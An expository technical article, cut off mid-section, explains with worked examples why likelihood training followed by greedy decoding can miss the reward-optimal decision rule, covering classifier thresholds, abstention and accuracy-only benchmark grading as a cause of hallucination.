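# Why maximum-likelihood training followed by greedy decoding need not give the reward-optimal decision rule

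## What do likelihood training, greedy decoding and the reward-optimal rule each do?

Maximum-likelihood training, the standard first stage in building a language model, adjusts the model's parameters to make the text in a training corpus as probable as possible. The trained model assigns a probability to every possible output, but a user wants one translation or one answer, so a further rule must produce a single output from these probabilities. The simplest such rule, greedy decoding, builds the output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, always taking the most probable next token.

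Most tasks also have a reward, a number that measures how good an output is. In decision theory, the Bayes decision rule chooses the output with the highest expected reward, so it changes when the reward changes. Greedy decoding does not depend on the reward, so the two can disagree even when the model's probabilities are perfect.

### Fitting the probabilities

Write $x$ for the input, say a German sentence, and $y$ for an output, say an English one. Translators do not all write the same English sentence, so the data contain a spread of answers. The true distribution $p(y\mid x)$ is the share of cases in which the answer to $x$ is $y$. The model is a second distribution, $q(y\mid x)$, whose parameters training can change. Language models assemble it from next-token probabilities,

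$$q(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} q(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. For $N$ training pairs, the log-likelihood of the model is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q\big(y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)}\big),$$

and training pushes this number up. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so in practice the software scores each next-token prediction separately and adds up the scores.

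With unlimited data the average becomes an expectation under $p$. For a single input, adding and subtracting $\log p$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log q(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)\;-\;\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

The first sum does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative and equals zero only when $q=p$. Raising the likelihood therefore lowers the KL divergence, and the best attainable model is the true distribution.

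This conclusion holds only if the family of models contains $p$. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, observes that for language it generally does not. Training then approaches the member of the family closest to $p$ in KL divergence. The optimisation can also stop short of the best parameters. It is still useful to assume the ideal case, $q=p$, because any remaining loss of reward must then come from the decoding rule.

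The likelihood objective contains neither the reward nor anything that could stand in for it. When the correct answer is $y$, the score depends only on the probability that the model gave to $y$. Suppose the correct answer is the two-digit string 11 and the model gives it probability 0.5. The score is the same whether the model puts the other 0.5 on 10, which is half right, or on 00, which is wrong in both places. Averaged over many examples, the log score is still optimized only by the true probabilities, but information about which mistakes matter has to enter somewhere other than the likelihood objective.

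Domke's course notes, *Probabilistic Learning*, describe two ways to use a loss (the negative of a reward). One can apply the loss during training, by fitting a predictor for that particular loss. Or one can fit a distribution first and apply the loss only at test time, by choosing the guess with the lowest average loss under the fitted distribution. The second approach has the advantage that one can use the same fitted model with many losses and switch between them without refitting. But it requires applying the loss at test time, and greedy decoding omits that step.

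### Getting one output from the model

A trained model produces a probability distribution over outputs. Aboulalaâ points out that choosing a word from this distribution is a separate decision problem with its own loss function. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) defines a decision rule as a mapping from a distribution over outputs to a single output. Several such rules are in common use.

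Sampling draws the first token at random from $q(\cdot\mid x)$, the second from $q(\cdot\mid x,y_1)$, and so on until an end marker appears. By the product formula, the finished output is an exact draw from $q$. Sampling is a randomised rule, since the same distribution can yield different outputs. Many systems also divide the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and as the temperature falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

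Greedy decoding involves no chance:

$$\hat y_t=\arg\max_{v}\; q(v\mid x,\hat y_{<t}).$$

At each position it compares single tokens, given the tokens already chosen, and it never goes back.

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding chooses the mode, the single most probable complete output, $\arg\max_y q(y\mid x)$. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) classes greedy decoding as an approximate way to find the mode. Greedy decoding can miss the mode when the probability after a highly probable first token splits among many continuations, while a less probable first token leads to one continuation that is nearly certain. Huang and Yuan (2023), in *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks*, attribute the error to the false inference that the sequence AC must be more probable than BC because A is more probable than B. The textbook *Dive into Deep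 Learning* (2021) gives a four-step example in which greedy search produces an output of probability $0.5\times0.4\times0.4\times0.6=0.048$, although taking the second most probable token at one step would have led to a more probable output.

At each step, beam search extends each of its $k$ partial outputs by every possible token and keeps the $k$ most probable results. With $k=1$ it is greedy decoding. As $k$ grows without limit, it covers every output and returns the mode, which is the most probable complete output.

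Pachet and Roy (2026) proved in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that finding the mode, the most probable complete output, is NP-hard in general. This means that no efficient method works in all cases unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Their proof uses a deliberately contrived model built from a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables. The model first emits $m$ random bits, each with probability one half, which spell out an assignment of truth values. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the output ends there, with total probability $2^{-m}$. Otherwise the model adds one more symbol, chosen at random from two, so each such output has only half that probability. The mode therefore spells out a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. Although sampling from such a model is easy, a fast method for finding modes would solve the satisfiability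 problem, which is NP-hard.

This is a worst-case result, and particular models may be more tractable. Huang and Yuan note that a backtracking search has found exact modes for translation models in a realistic amount of time, though it was computationally demanding. For everyday use, greedy decoding and narrow beams need far less computation. Google used greedy decoding in its 2023 report on the Gemini models, according to Welleck and colleagues. But Qwen, in the documentation for its Qwen3 models, warns users against greedy decoding in thinking mode (where the model writes out its reasoning first), citing degraded performance and endless repetition.

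All of these rules have one thing in common. Each takes the distribution as its only input, and none takes the reward.

### Choosing for the reward

Let $r(\hat y,y)$ be the reward for producing $\hat y$ when the correct answer is $y$. Before anyone reveals the answer, the value of an output is its expected reward,

$$V(\hat y\mid x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,r(\hat y,y).$$

The Bayes decision rule picks, for each input, the output with the highest value:

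$$\delta^*(x)=\arg\max_{\hat y}\,V(\hat y\mid x).$$

The regret of any other rule $\delta$ is the expected reward it gives up,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[V(\delta^*(x)\mid x)-V(\delta(x)\mid x)\big],$$

which is zero for the Bayes rule and cannot be negative for any rule.

A label-matching reward, such as $r(\hat y,y)$, compares the output with a correct answer from the data. An output reward, such as a test of whether a program runs, depends only on the input and the output, so the output's value does not depend on $p$.

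The two label-matching rewards that matter most for sequences are exact-match reward, which is 1 if the whole output equals the answer and 0 otherwise, and per-symbol reward, which is the fraction of positions at which the output and answer agree. Under exact match, the sum in $V$ keeps only the term with $y=\hat y$, so $V(\hat y\mid x)=p(\hat y\mid x)$ and the Bayes rule is to output the mode. Other rewards have different optimal rules. For numerical answers, *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the optimal rule for several common measures, including the mean of the distribution for squared error and the median for absolute error.

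In their example, a model has to guess a review's star rating. It gives probability 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five stars. Five is the most probable rating, but a guess of five misses by four stars with probability 0.3 and by two stars with probability 0.3, for an average error of 1.8 stars. A guess of three misses by two stars with probability 0.7, for an average error of 1.4 stars, the lowest of any rating. If only exact guesses count, five is the correct choice.

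Daheim and Gurevych (2026) warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* that the reward-optimal rule is guaranteed to be optimal only for the utility it is given. If that utility is poorly chosen, the output is optimal for the wrong objective.

In practice $p$ is unknown, so the usual substitute is to run the same calculation with the model's $q$, which is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) defines the regret from doing this when the model is wrong. In terms of reward, the regret is the value of the output that is best under $p$ minus the value of the output that is best under $q$, both computed under $p$. A system can therefore lose reward through bad probabilities or through a rule that does not suit the reward, and we can't tell which from the regret alone.

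### A two-symbol example

A very small case is enough to separate the rules. Fix one input, and let the answer consist of two binary symbols with

$$p(11)=0.32,\qquad p(10)=0.28,\qquad p(00)=0.40,\qquad p(01)=0.$$

Likelihood training recovers these numbers. If 100 training answers arrive in exactly these proportions, 60 of them begin with 1, so the part of the log-likelihood that concerns the first symbol is $60\log\theta+40\log(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model's probability of a 1. Its maximum is at $\theta=0.6$. The fitted probability of a second 1 is $32/60$, or about 0.53, after a first 1 and zero after a first 0. A model that always answers 00 would be the best possible policy under exact match, but its log-likelihood would be minus infinity because it gives zero probability to 60 of the 100 training answers.

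Greedy decoding from the perfect model picks 1 first, because 0.60 exceeds 0.40, and then 1 again, because 0.53 exceeds 0.47, so it returns 11. The mode is 00, which has probability 0.40, compared with 0.32 for 11 and 0.28 for 10. Beam search with two partial outputs would find 00, because it keeps both first symbols and then compares all three sequences.

| Output | Rule that returns it | Expected exact-match reward | Expected per-symbol reward |
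|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Greedy decoding | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 00 | Mode (Bayes rule for exact match) | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 10 | Bayes rule for per-symbol reward | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| A random draw | Sampling | 0.34 | 0.54 |

For the three fixed outputs, the exact-match column repeats their probabilities. In the per-symbol column, an answer of 11 earns full reward when the truth is 11 and half when it is 10, for an expected reward of $0.32+0.14=0.46$. An answer of 00 earns full reward when the truth is 00 and half when it is 10, for $0.40+0.14=0.54$. The output 10 is the least probable of the three, but it shares a symbol with each of the others, so it always earns at least half the reward, and its expected reward is $0.28+0.16+0.20=0.64$.

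Per-symbol reward adds up over positions, so we can maximize its expected value by choosing the likelier symbol at each position separately. The first symbol is 1 with probability 0.60, and the second is 0 with probability $0.28+0.40=0.68$, so the best output is 10, with an average reward of 0.64. Greedy decoding goes wrong at the second position because it picks the likeliest symbol after a 1. That would be correct if the first symbol were certain to be 1, but its probability is only 60%, and in all of the remaining cases the second symbol is 0.

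Greedy decoding therefore has a regret of 0.08 under exact match and 0.18 under per-symbol reward, even though the model has no error. The regret can be much larger for longer outputs. With only one symbol to choose, greedy decoding would pick the mode, so this problem does not arise for an ordinary classifier scored on accuracy.

Sampling does better than greedy decoding on both rewards. Its expected reward is the average of the values in the table, weighted by each output's probability: $0.32^2+0.28^2+0.40^2\approx0.341$ for exact match, and $0.32\times0.46+0.28\times0.64+0.40\times0.54\approx0.542$ per symbol. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so sampling never beats the Bayes rule. It can beat a rule that always picks an output of below-average value, as greedy decoding does here by picking 11, which is below average on both rewards. On per-symbol reward, sampling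 also beats the mode by about 0.002.

Some rewards do suit greedy decoding. If only the first symbol counted, 11 would earn 0.60, and nothing could earn more.

A faulty model can lose the same amount of reward even with the correct decision rule, which for exact match is to choose the mode. Suppose $q$ assigns probability 0.38 to 11, 0.28 to 10 and 0.34 to 00, so the rule chooses 11. Under the true distribution, the expected reward is 0.32 for 11 and 0.40 for 00. The regret is therefore 0.08, the same as for greedy decoding with perfect probabilities. Better training would remove the faulty model's regret, but it would not help greedy decoding, because the probabilities there are already correct.

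## Why does choosing the most probable class work for a classifier, and when does it stop working?

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". People usually judge it by accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. When accuracy is the reward, the most probable label is the reward-optimal output, and greedy decoding finds it in a single step. This result assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, that the classifier must always answer, and that the score is a plain average over inputs. Learning the right label from data also requires a model family that can closely approximate the true probabilities.

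### The top class under 0-1 reward

Let the labels be $1,\dots,K$, and let $p(k\mid x)$ be the true probability that the correct label for input $x$ is $k$. Accuracy uses 0-1 reward, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. This is exact-match reward applied to a single label, so, as with whole outputs, the expected reward of answering $k$ is the probability that $k$ is correct. Thus $V(k\mid x)=p(k\mid x)$, and the best answer is the most probable label. Overall accuracy is the average of these values over inputs, and the choice on one input does not restrict the choice on another, so choosing the most probable label for every input maximizes overall accuracy.

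That accuracy can still be well below 100%. If 60% of readers would label a certain kind of message as spam and 40% would not, the best classifier agrees with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. A classifier that draws its label at random from the same probabilities agrees only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. With a single symbol, sampling can never beat greedy decoding, although it did in the two-symbol example.

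If every label is a single token, nothing follows it, so comparing tokens is the same as comparing complete outputs. Developers who use a language model as a classifier can replace longer labels with single-token codes, such as A or B, to get the same result.

### How accurate the probabilities need to be

In practice the classifier chooses $\hat k$, the most probable class under its own distribution $q$. If $k^*$ is the most probable class under the true distribution $p$, the regret on input $x$ is $p(k^*\mid x)-p(\hat k\mid x)$. The model's probabilities affect this regret only by determining which class is $\hat k$.

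A badly calibrated model can therefore make optimal decisions. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 0.55 and 0.45. A model that assigns them 0.99 and 0.01 is far too confident, but it has zero regret because it picks the more probable class. A model that assigns 0.49 and 0.51 is off by only 0.06, but it picks the less probable class, which lowers expected accuracy by 0.10. Yet the second model has the higher expected log-likelihood, about $-0.70$ compared with $-2.08$ for the overconfident model.

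Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose half of all inputs have a 0.9 probability of belonging to class 1 and the other half have a 0.3 probability. A model that assigns class 1 a probability of 0.6 on every input is calibrated, since 60% of the inputs do belong to class 1. If it chooses the most probable class, it always predicts class 1 and is right 60% of the time. A classifier that distinguished the two halves would predict class 1 only for the first half and be right 80% of the time.

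Training a model directly on 0-1 reward does not teach it to match the true class probabilities. If the model answers $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, its expected reward is $\sum_k \pi_k\,p(k\mid x)$, which is largest when $\pi$ puts all its probability on the top class, even if that class has a true probability of only 0.55. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, therefore expect a model trained with this reward to be overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints measurements by OpenAI that fit this pattern. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after likelihood training and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model on rewards.

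With two classes, a bound relates the lost accuracy to the error in the estimated probabilities. Suppose the true probability of class 1 is $\eta(x)$, the model's estimate is $\hat\eta(x)$, and the classifier answers 1 when $\hat\eta(x)\ge\tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise. Answering 1 is wrong with probability $1-\eta(x)$, and answering 0 is wrong with probability $\eta(x)$, so choosing the worse answer adds $|2\eta(x)-1|$ to the probability of error.

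If the classifier and the Bayes rule agree on an input, the regret there is zero. If they disagree, $\eta(x)$ and $\hat\eta(x)$ lie on opposite sides of $\tfrac12$ (or one of them lies exactly on it). The distance from $\eta(x)$ to $\tfrac12$ then cannot exceed the distance from $\eta(x)$ to $\hat\eta(x)$, so

$$|2\eta(x)-1| = 2\,\big|\eta(x)-\tfrac12\big|\;\le\;2\,\big|\hat\eta(x)-\eta(x)\big|.$$

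Averaging over inputs gives the result:

$$\text{excess error}\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E_x\big|\hat\eta(x)-\eta(x)\big|.$$

No factor smaller than 2 would work in general. If the true probability is 0.51 and the estimate is just under 0.50, the estimate is off by just over 0.01 and the excess error is 0.02.

For most data the bound is pessimistic, because a probability error changes the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of $\tfrac12$. If every true probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9, a model can be off by 0.2 on every input and still choose the more probable class every time, although the bound allows an excess error of 0.4.

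The bound also explains why likelihood training tends to produce accurate classifiers. By Pinsker's inequality, $|\hat\eta-\eta|$ is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence that likelihood training reduces. The excess error is therefore at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}]}$. An average divergence of 0.005 (in natural-log units) guarantees an excess error of at most 0.1, and guaranteeing 0.01 requires a divergence a hundred times smaller. *Multi-Label Learning with Stronger Consistency Guarantees* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) reports the same square-root dependence for the logistic loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of a two-class model. Similar bounds hold for more classes and for other bounded rewards, as long as the decision rule matches the reward.

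### When mistakes have different costs

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability $\eta$. A false negative, which means leaving a sick patient untreated, costs $c_{FN}$. A false positive, which means treating a healthy one, costs $c_{FP}$. Treating has an expected cost of $c_{FP}(1-\eta)$, and not treating has an expected cost of $c_{FN}\,\eta$. Treating is cheaper when

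$$\eta\;>\;\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If both errors have equal loss, the threshold is $\tfrac12$ and the rule again picks the most probable class. If a missed disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the threshold is $1/11$, or about 0.09. For a patient with a 0.2 probability of disease, the most probable class is "healthy". But sending the patient home has an expected loss of $10\times0.2=2.0$, while treatment has an expected loss of $1\times0.8=0.8$.

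The top-class rule gives up 1.2 on every such patient. A more accurate model would not reduce this loss, since 0.2 is already the correct probability. Comparing the probability with $1/11$ instead of $1/2$ would fix the problem. This comparison is impossible if the system passes on only the word "healthy", because the probability could then be 0.01 or 0.49.

Moving the threshold also makes calibration matter near the new threshold. A model that gave this patient a probability of 0.05 would still have the correct top class, so it would have no regret under 0-1 reward. Under the unequal penalties, however, 0.05 is below the threshold of $1/11$, so the model's estimate leads to the wrong treatment.

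*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) extends the bound above to this setting. If the costs are scaled so that a false positive costs $\tau$ and a false negative $1-\tau$, the best threshold is $\tau$ and the excess cost is at most $\mathbb E_x|\hat\eta(x)-\eta(x)|$. With the original costs of 1 and 10, the bound is 11 times larger. For the patient whose probability the model puts at 0.05 instead of 0.2, the bound is $11\times0.15=1.65$ and the actual excess cost is 1.2.

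Likelihood training helps here because it pushes the probabilities towards the observed frequencies as well as getting the top class right. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for a weak form of this. They take all the outputs to which a model gives more than some fixed probability, multiply those probabilities by a common factor, and rescale the whole distribution to sum to 1. When the factor is 1, the rate at which the training loss changes with the factor equals the gap between the total probability the model gives this group and the group's true total. If the gap is not zero, a small change in the factor would improve the likelihood, so training has not reached an optimum. The argument covers only models flexible enough to make such an adjustment, and it shows that the total for a group is right, not that the probabilities for each patient are.

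### When the classifier may decline to answer

Many applications allow another response: the system can say "I don't know" or pass the case to a person. Fix a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and let a correct answer score $+1$, a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$ and "I don't know" 0. If the best available answer is correct with probability $c$, giving it has an expected score of

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{c-t}{1-t}.$$

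This is positive only when $c>t$, so answering is worthwhile only above confidence $t$. When it is, the most probable class is still the best answer, since every wrong answer has the same penalty.

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Suppose a model asked for a birthday gives three dates probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With a penalty of 1, the top date has an expected score of $0.40-0.60=-0.20$, so the right response is "I don't know".

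Greedy decoding would not reliably find that response. Likelihood training makes the probability of "I don't know" match how often people wrote it after similar questions. That frequency has no fixed relation to whether the best answer's probability of being correct exceeds $t$, and it doesn't change when the penalty does. Either the system must compare the answer's probability of being correct with $t$ explicitly, or further training must teach the model to do so.

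The document classifier that Antunes and colleagues designed for a public legal office routes court letters through an organization chart, choosing a branch at each level. One of its options is "none of these", an ordinary label that is sometimes correct. Separately, routing stops if the top option's probability falls below an explicit threshold, and the case then goes to a person. The designers choose the threshold that lets the system decide as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate below a target.

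### Accuracy-only grading and the replies

Most tests of language models give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. This is the scoring scheme above with $t=0$, so any answer with a non-zero chance of being right is worth giving. Kalai and colleagues argue that such grading is a main reason models still hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible but false statements.

When a correct answer earns a point and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn 0, "I don't know" never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes. Some candidate answer is correct, so if there are finitely many candidates, at least one has a positive probability of being correct and therefore an expected score above 0.

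Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for declining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers on a scale and may give partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same point about MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. On MMLU, with four options per question, a random guess scores 0.25 on average and declining scores 0.

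Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) present a revised version of the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. Their example comes from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who picks models by accuracy would prefer o4-mini.

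As a remedy, they propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust its threshold. They tested how this would affect the choice between two systems, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The first system was the plain model. The second asked the model for two answers, had the same model judge whether they were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not.

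| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated: plain | Accuracy, rule not stated: with check | Score with stated penalty of 1: plain | Score with stated penalty of 1: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The consistency check reduced accuracy and raised the penalized score for all four models. It also scored higher when the stated penalty was zero, but for that case the experimenters changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. The results show that changing the grading rule can change which system looks better. Determining how much developers' use of accuracy has contributed to hallucination would require evidence about how models are selected and trained, which these results don't provide.

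Stating the rule was not enough to make the models follow it well. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four plain models scored below zero, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that a score with only three outcomes leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

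Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the whole approach in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, learns statistical associations among words but has no representation of what is true, so where the training data are sparse it produces text that merely sounds coherent. In their view, a transformer cannot abstain because it must always continue the text, and rewards can change its style but cannot teach it to recognize when an answer lacks support. They report that an external checker, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail, eliminated false answers in their experiments.

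This objection is partly too strong. A model that continues text can still decline to answer, because "I don't know" is itself a continuation, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it as a pattern. The important question is whether training can make the model produce it for the right questions. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues seemed to show that it could not. They trained a model with randomly chosen targets $t$ stated in the prompt, and its error rate hardly changed with the target.

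*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to the training algorithm, which samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses decline to answer and two are wrong, the wrong ones receive a normalized value of about $-1.73$ whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the model received almost no information about the target.

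He and colleagues removed the division. They also multiplied all rewards by a positive factor that shrinks for high targets, because the penalty $t/(1-t)$ grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. Scaling every reward equally does not move the threshold, but it keeps a few heavily penalized questions from dominating the training. With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters did respond to the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

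Their results also partly support the objection. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of the factual test, a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, got about 8% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. After ordinary training on correct answers, its accuracy fell short of the target by 0.372 on average. The new method reduced the shortfall only to 0.368, so the answers the model still gave were little more trustworthy. Its overall score rose from $-0.309$ to $-0.132$ because training with the reward made it decline more often, but always declining would have scored 0.

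Missing knowledge and poor incentives can thus produce the same wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues name both as causes. They show that likelihood training leads to errors even on error-free data when facts follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model is expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training fails to remove such errors because of how answers are graded. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that they do not separate the two causes empirically, and proposes doing so by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve the fact in both cases, but the honest response differs.

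### When the score depends on the whole population

For a rare label, such as fraud among card payments, accuracy is a poor measure, because a classifier that never reports fraud is almost always right. A common alternative is the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive, with recall, the share of positive items that the classifier flags. If TP, FP and FN are the population's shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives, then

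$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

F1 is a ratio of two totals, so we can't work out the value of flagging one item from that item alone. Flagging it adds to the denominator and may add to the numerator, and how much the larger denominator lowers F1 depends on the other items.

The best rule still compares a probability with a threshold. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the classifier flags $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\pi$ be the overall share of positives. The true positives amount to $\mathbb E[h\,\eta]$, and the denominator is the share of flagged items plus the share of positive items, so

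$$F_1(h)=\frac{2\,\mathbb E[h(x)\,\eta(x)]}{\mathbb E[h(x)]+\pi}.$$

Call the highest achievable value $F^*$. Every rule satisfies $F_1(h)\le F^*$, and multiplying out the fraction turns this into

$$\mathbb E\big[h(x)\,(2\eta(x)-F^*)\big]\;\le\;F^*\pi,$$

with equality for the best rule. The best rule therefore makes the left side as large as possible, which it does by flagging exactly those items for which $2\eta(x)-F^*$ is positive. The optimal threshold is $F^*/2$.

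Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only if perfect classification is possible. The threshold also depends on $F^*$, which is a property of the whole population. In the following two populations, each item has a probability of 0.9, 0.4 or 0 of being positive, and only the proportions of the three kinds of item differ.

| Population | Share with probability 0.9 / 0.4 / 0 | F1 if only the 0.9 items are flagged | F1 if the 0.4 items are flagged too | Optimal threshold |
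|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% / 30% / 50% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| B | 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The same item, with a probability of 0.4, should be flagged in population A but not in population B. Choosing the most probable class would flag it in neither. This rule differs more from the best rule when the label is rare and hard to predict. If every item has a 1% probability of being positive, choosing the most probable class flags nothing and has an F1 of 0, while the best rule flags everything and has an F1 of about 0.02.

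Because the best threshold depends on the population, practitioners usually choose it using a sample of labelled data. Kumar tries several ways of setting thresholds on 200 labelled examples and keeps the one with the highest F1. These examples have to resemble the cases the classifier will be used on, because a change in the mix of cases changes the best threshold even if all the probabilities remain correct. Some researchers instead compute F1 within a single item that can have several labels, which requires a different optimal rule.

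### When the family of models is too small

The discussion of likelihood training so far has assumed that the fitted probabilities approach the true ones. If no model in the family can get close to the true probabilities, the one that maximizes likelihood may classify poorly even under 0-1 reward.

Training on accuracy directly would avoid this, but it is computationally hard for most families of models. A small change to the parameters usually alters no decision, so accuracy stays the same and gives the optimizer no direction to follow. Developers therefore optimize a smoother stand-in, called a surrogate loss, and the most common one is the negative log-likelihood. Statisticians call a surrogate Bayes-consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. Mao and colleagues stress that this guarantee holds only in the limit, and only when the family contains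 all measurable functions, which no practical family does.

A one-parameter example shows what can go wrong. Let the input be a single number, and let the model be

$$q(1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}},$$

where training can change only $w$. In the data, 70% of inputs have $x=1$ and belong to class 1, and 30% have $x=10$ and belong to class 0. For positive inputs, a model with $w>0$ always answers 1 and a model with $w<0$ always answers 0. The best classifier in the family therefore has $w>0$ and an error rate of 30%.

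Likelihood training chooses the other sign. At $w=0$ the model gives both classes a probability of one half, and the slope of the average log-likelihood is

$$0.7\times\tfrac12\times1\;-\;0.3\times\tfrac12\times10=-1.15.$$

The log-likelihood of this model is concave in $w$ and has a negative slope at $w=0$, so its single peak lies below zero, at $w\approx-0.19$. The fitted model gives class 1 a probability of 0.45 at $x=1$ and 0.13 at $x=10$. It therefore predicts class 0 everywhere and is wrong on 70% of inputs.

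Any positive $w$ would classify more inputs correctly, but the model's log-odds for the wrong answer at $x=10$ would be ten times its log-odds for the right answer at $x=1$. Confident errors lower the log-likelihood sharply, so maximizing it means misclassifying the larger group to avoid them. The gap in error rate between the likelihood optimum and the best classifier in the family can be made arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points. With 99% of inputs at $x=1$ and 1% at $x=100$, the likelihood optimum is wrong 99% of the time and the best classifier 1% of the time.

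More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the true proportions. A richer family that let the model add a constant to $wx$ would help, because the model could then place its boundary between 1 and 10, and raising the likelihood would lead to a classifier with no errors. The result is also consistent with the earlier two-class bound. In the 70–30 example, the mean absolute error of the fitted probabilities is about 0.42, which allows an excess error of up to 0.84, and the actual excess over the Bayes rule is 0.70. The probability error cannot shrink any further because the family is too small.

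H-consistency bounds, which Mao and colleagues extend to problems with several labels, make the role of the family explicit. Here $H$ stands for the family. For a single label they have the form

$$R(h)-R^*_H+M_H\;\le\;\Gamma\big(L(h)-L^*_H+M^L_H\big).$$

$R(h)$ is the error rate of a model $h$, $L(h)$ is its surrogate loss, and the starred terms are the lowest values any model in the family attains. $\Gamma$ is an increasing function that behaves like a square root for the logistic loss. The two $M$ terms, known as minimizability gaps, measure how much worse the family does when one set of parameters must be used for all inputs than when the parameters can be chosen separately for each input.

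In the 70–30 example, choosing $w$ separately for each input could bring both the error rate and the loss to zero. Each gap therefore equals the best value in the family, 0.30 for the error rate and about 0.60 for the loss. At the likelihood optimum, $L(h)-L^*_H$ is zero, but the gap of 0.60 remains on the right-hand side. With $\Gamma(u)=\sqrt{2u}$, which follows from Pinsker's inequality, the bound becomes $0.40+0.30\le1.09$. The bound holds, but it is loose enough to allow likelihood training to be 40 percentage points less accurate than the best classifier in the family.

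The gaps vanish when the family's best surrogate loss is as low as any function can achieve. The bound then guarantees that a model trained close to the likelihood optimum also comes close to the best accuracy. A large neural network is far more flexible than a one-parameter model, so its gaps may be small on an ordinary classification task, but whether it is flexible enough depends on the distribution it is meant to fit.

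## Can greedy decoding fail when the model is perfect?

Suppose the model's distribution $q$ equals the true distribution $p$. Choosing the most probable option is then optimal for a single label scored on accuracy. When the output has several tokens and is scored on exact match, the optimal output is the most probable full sequence (the mode), but greedy decoding can miss it. This can reduce the expected reward by almost 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

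### How the likelier first token leads away from the mode

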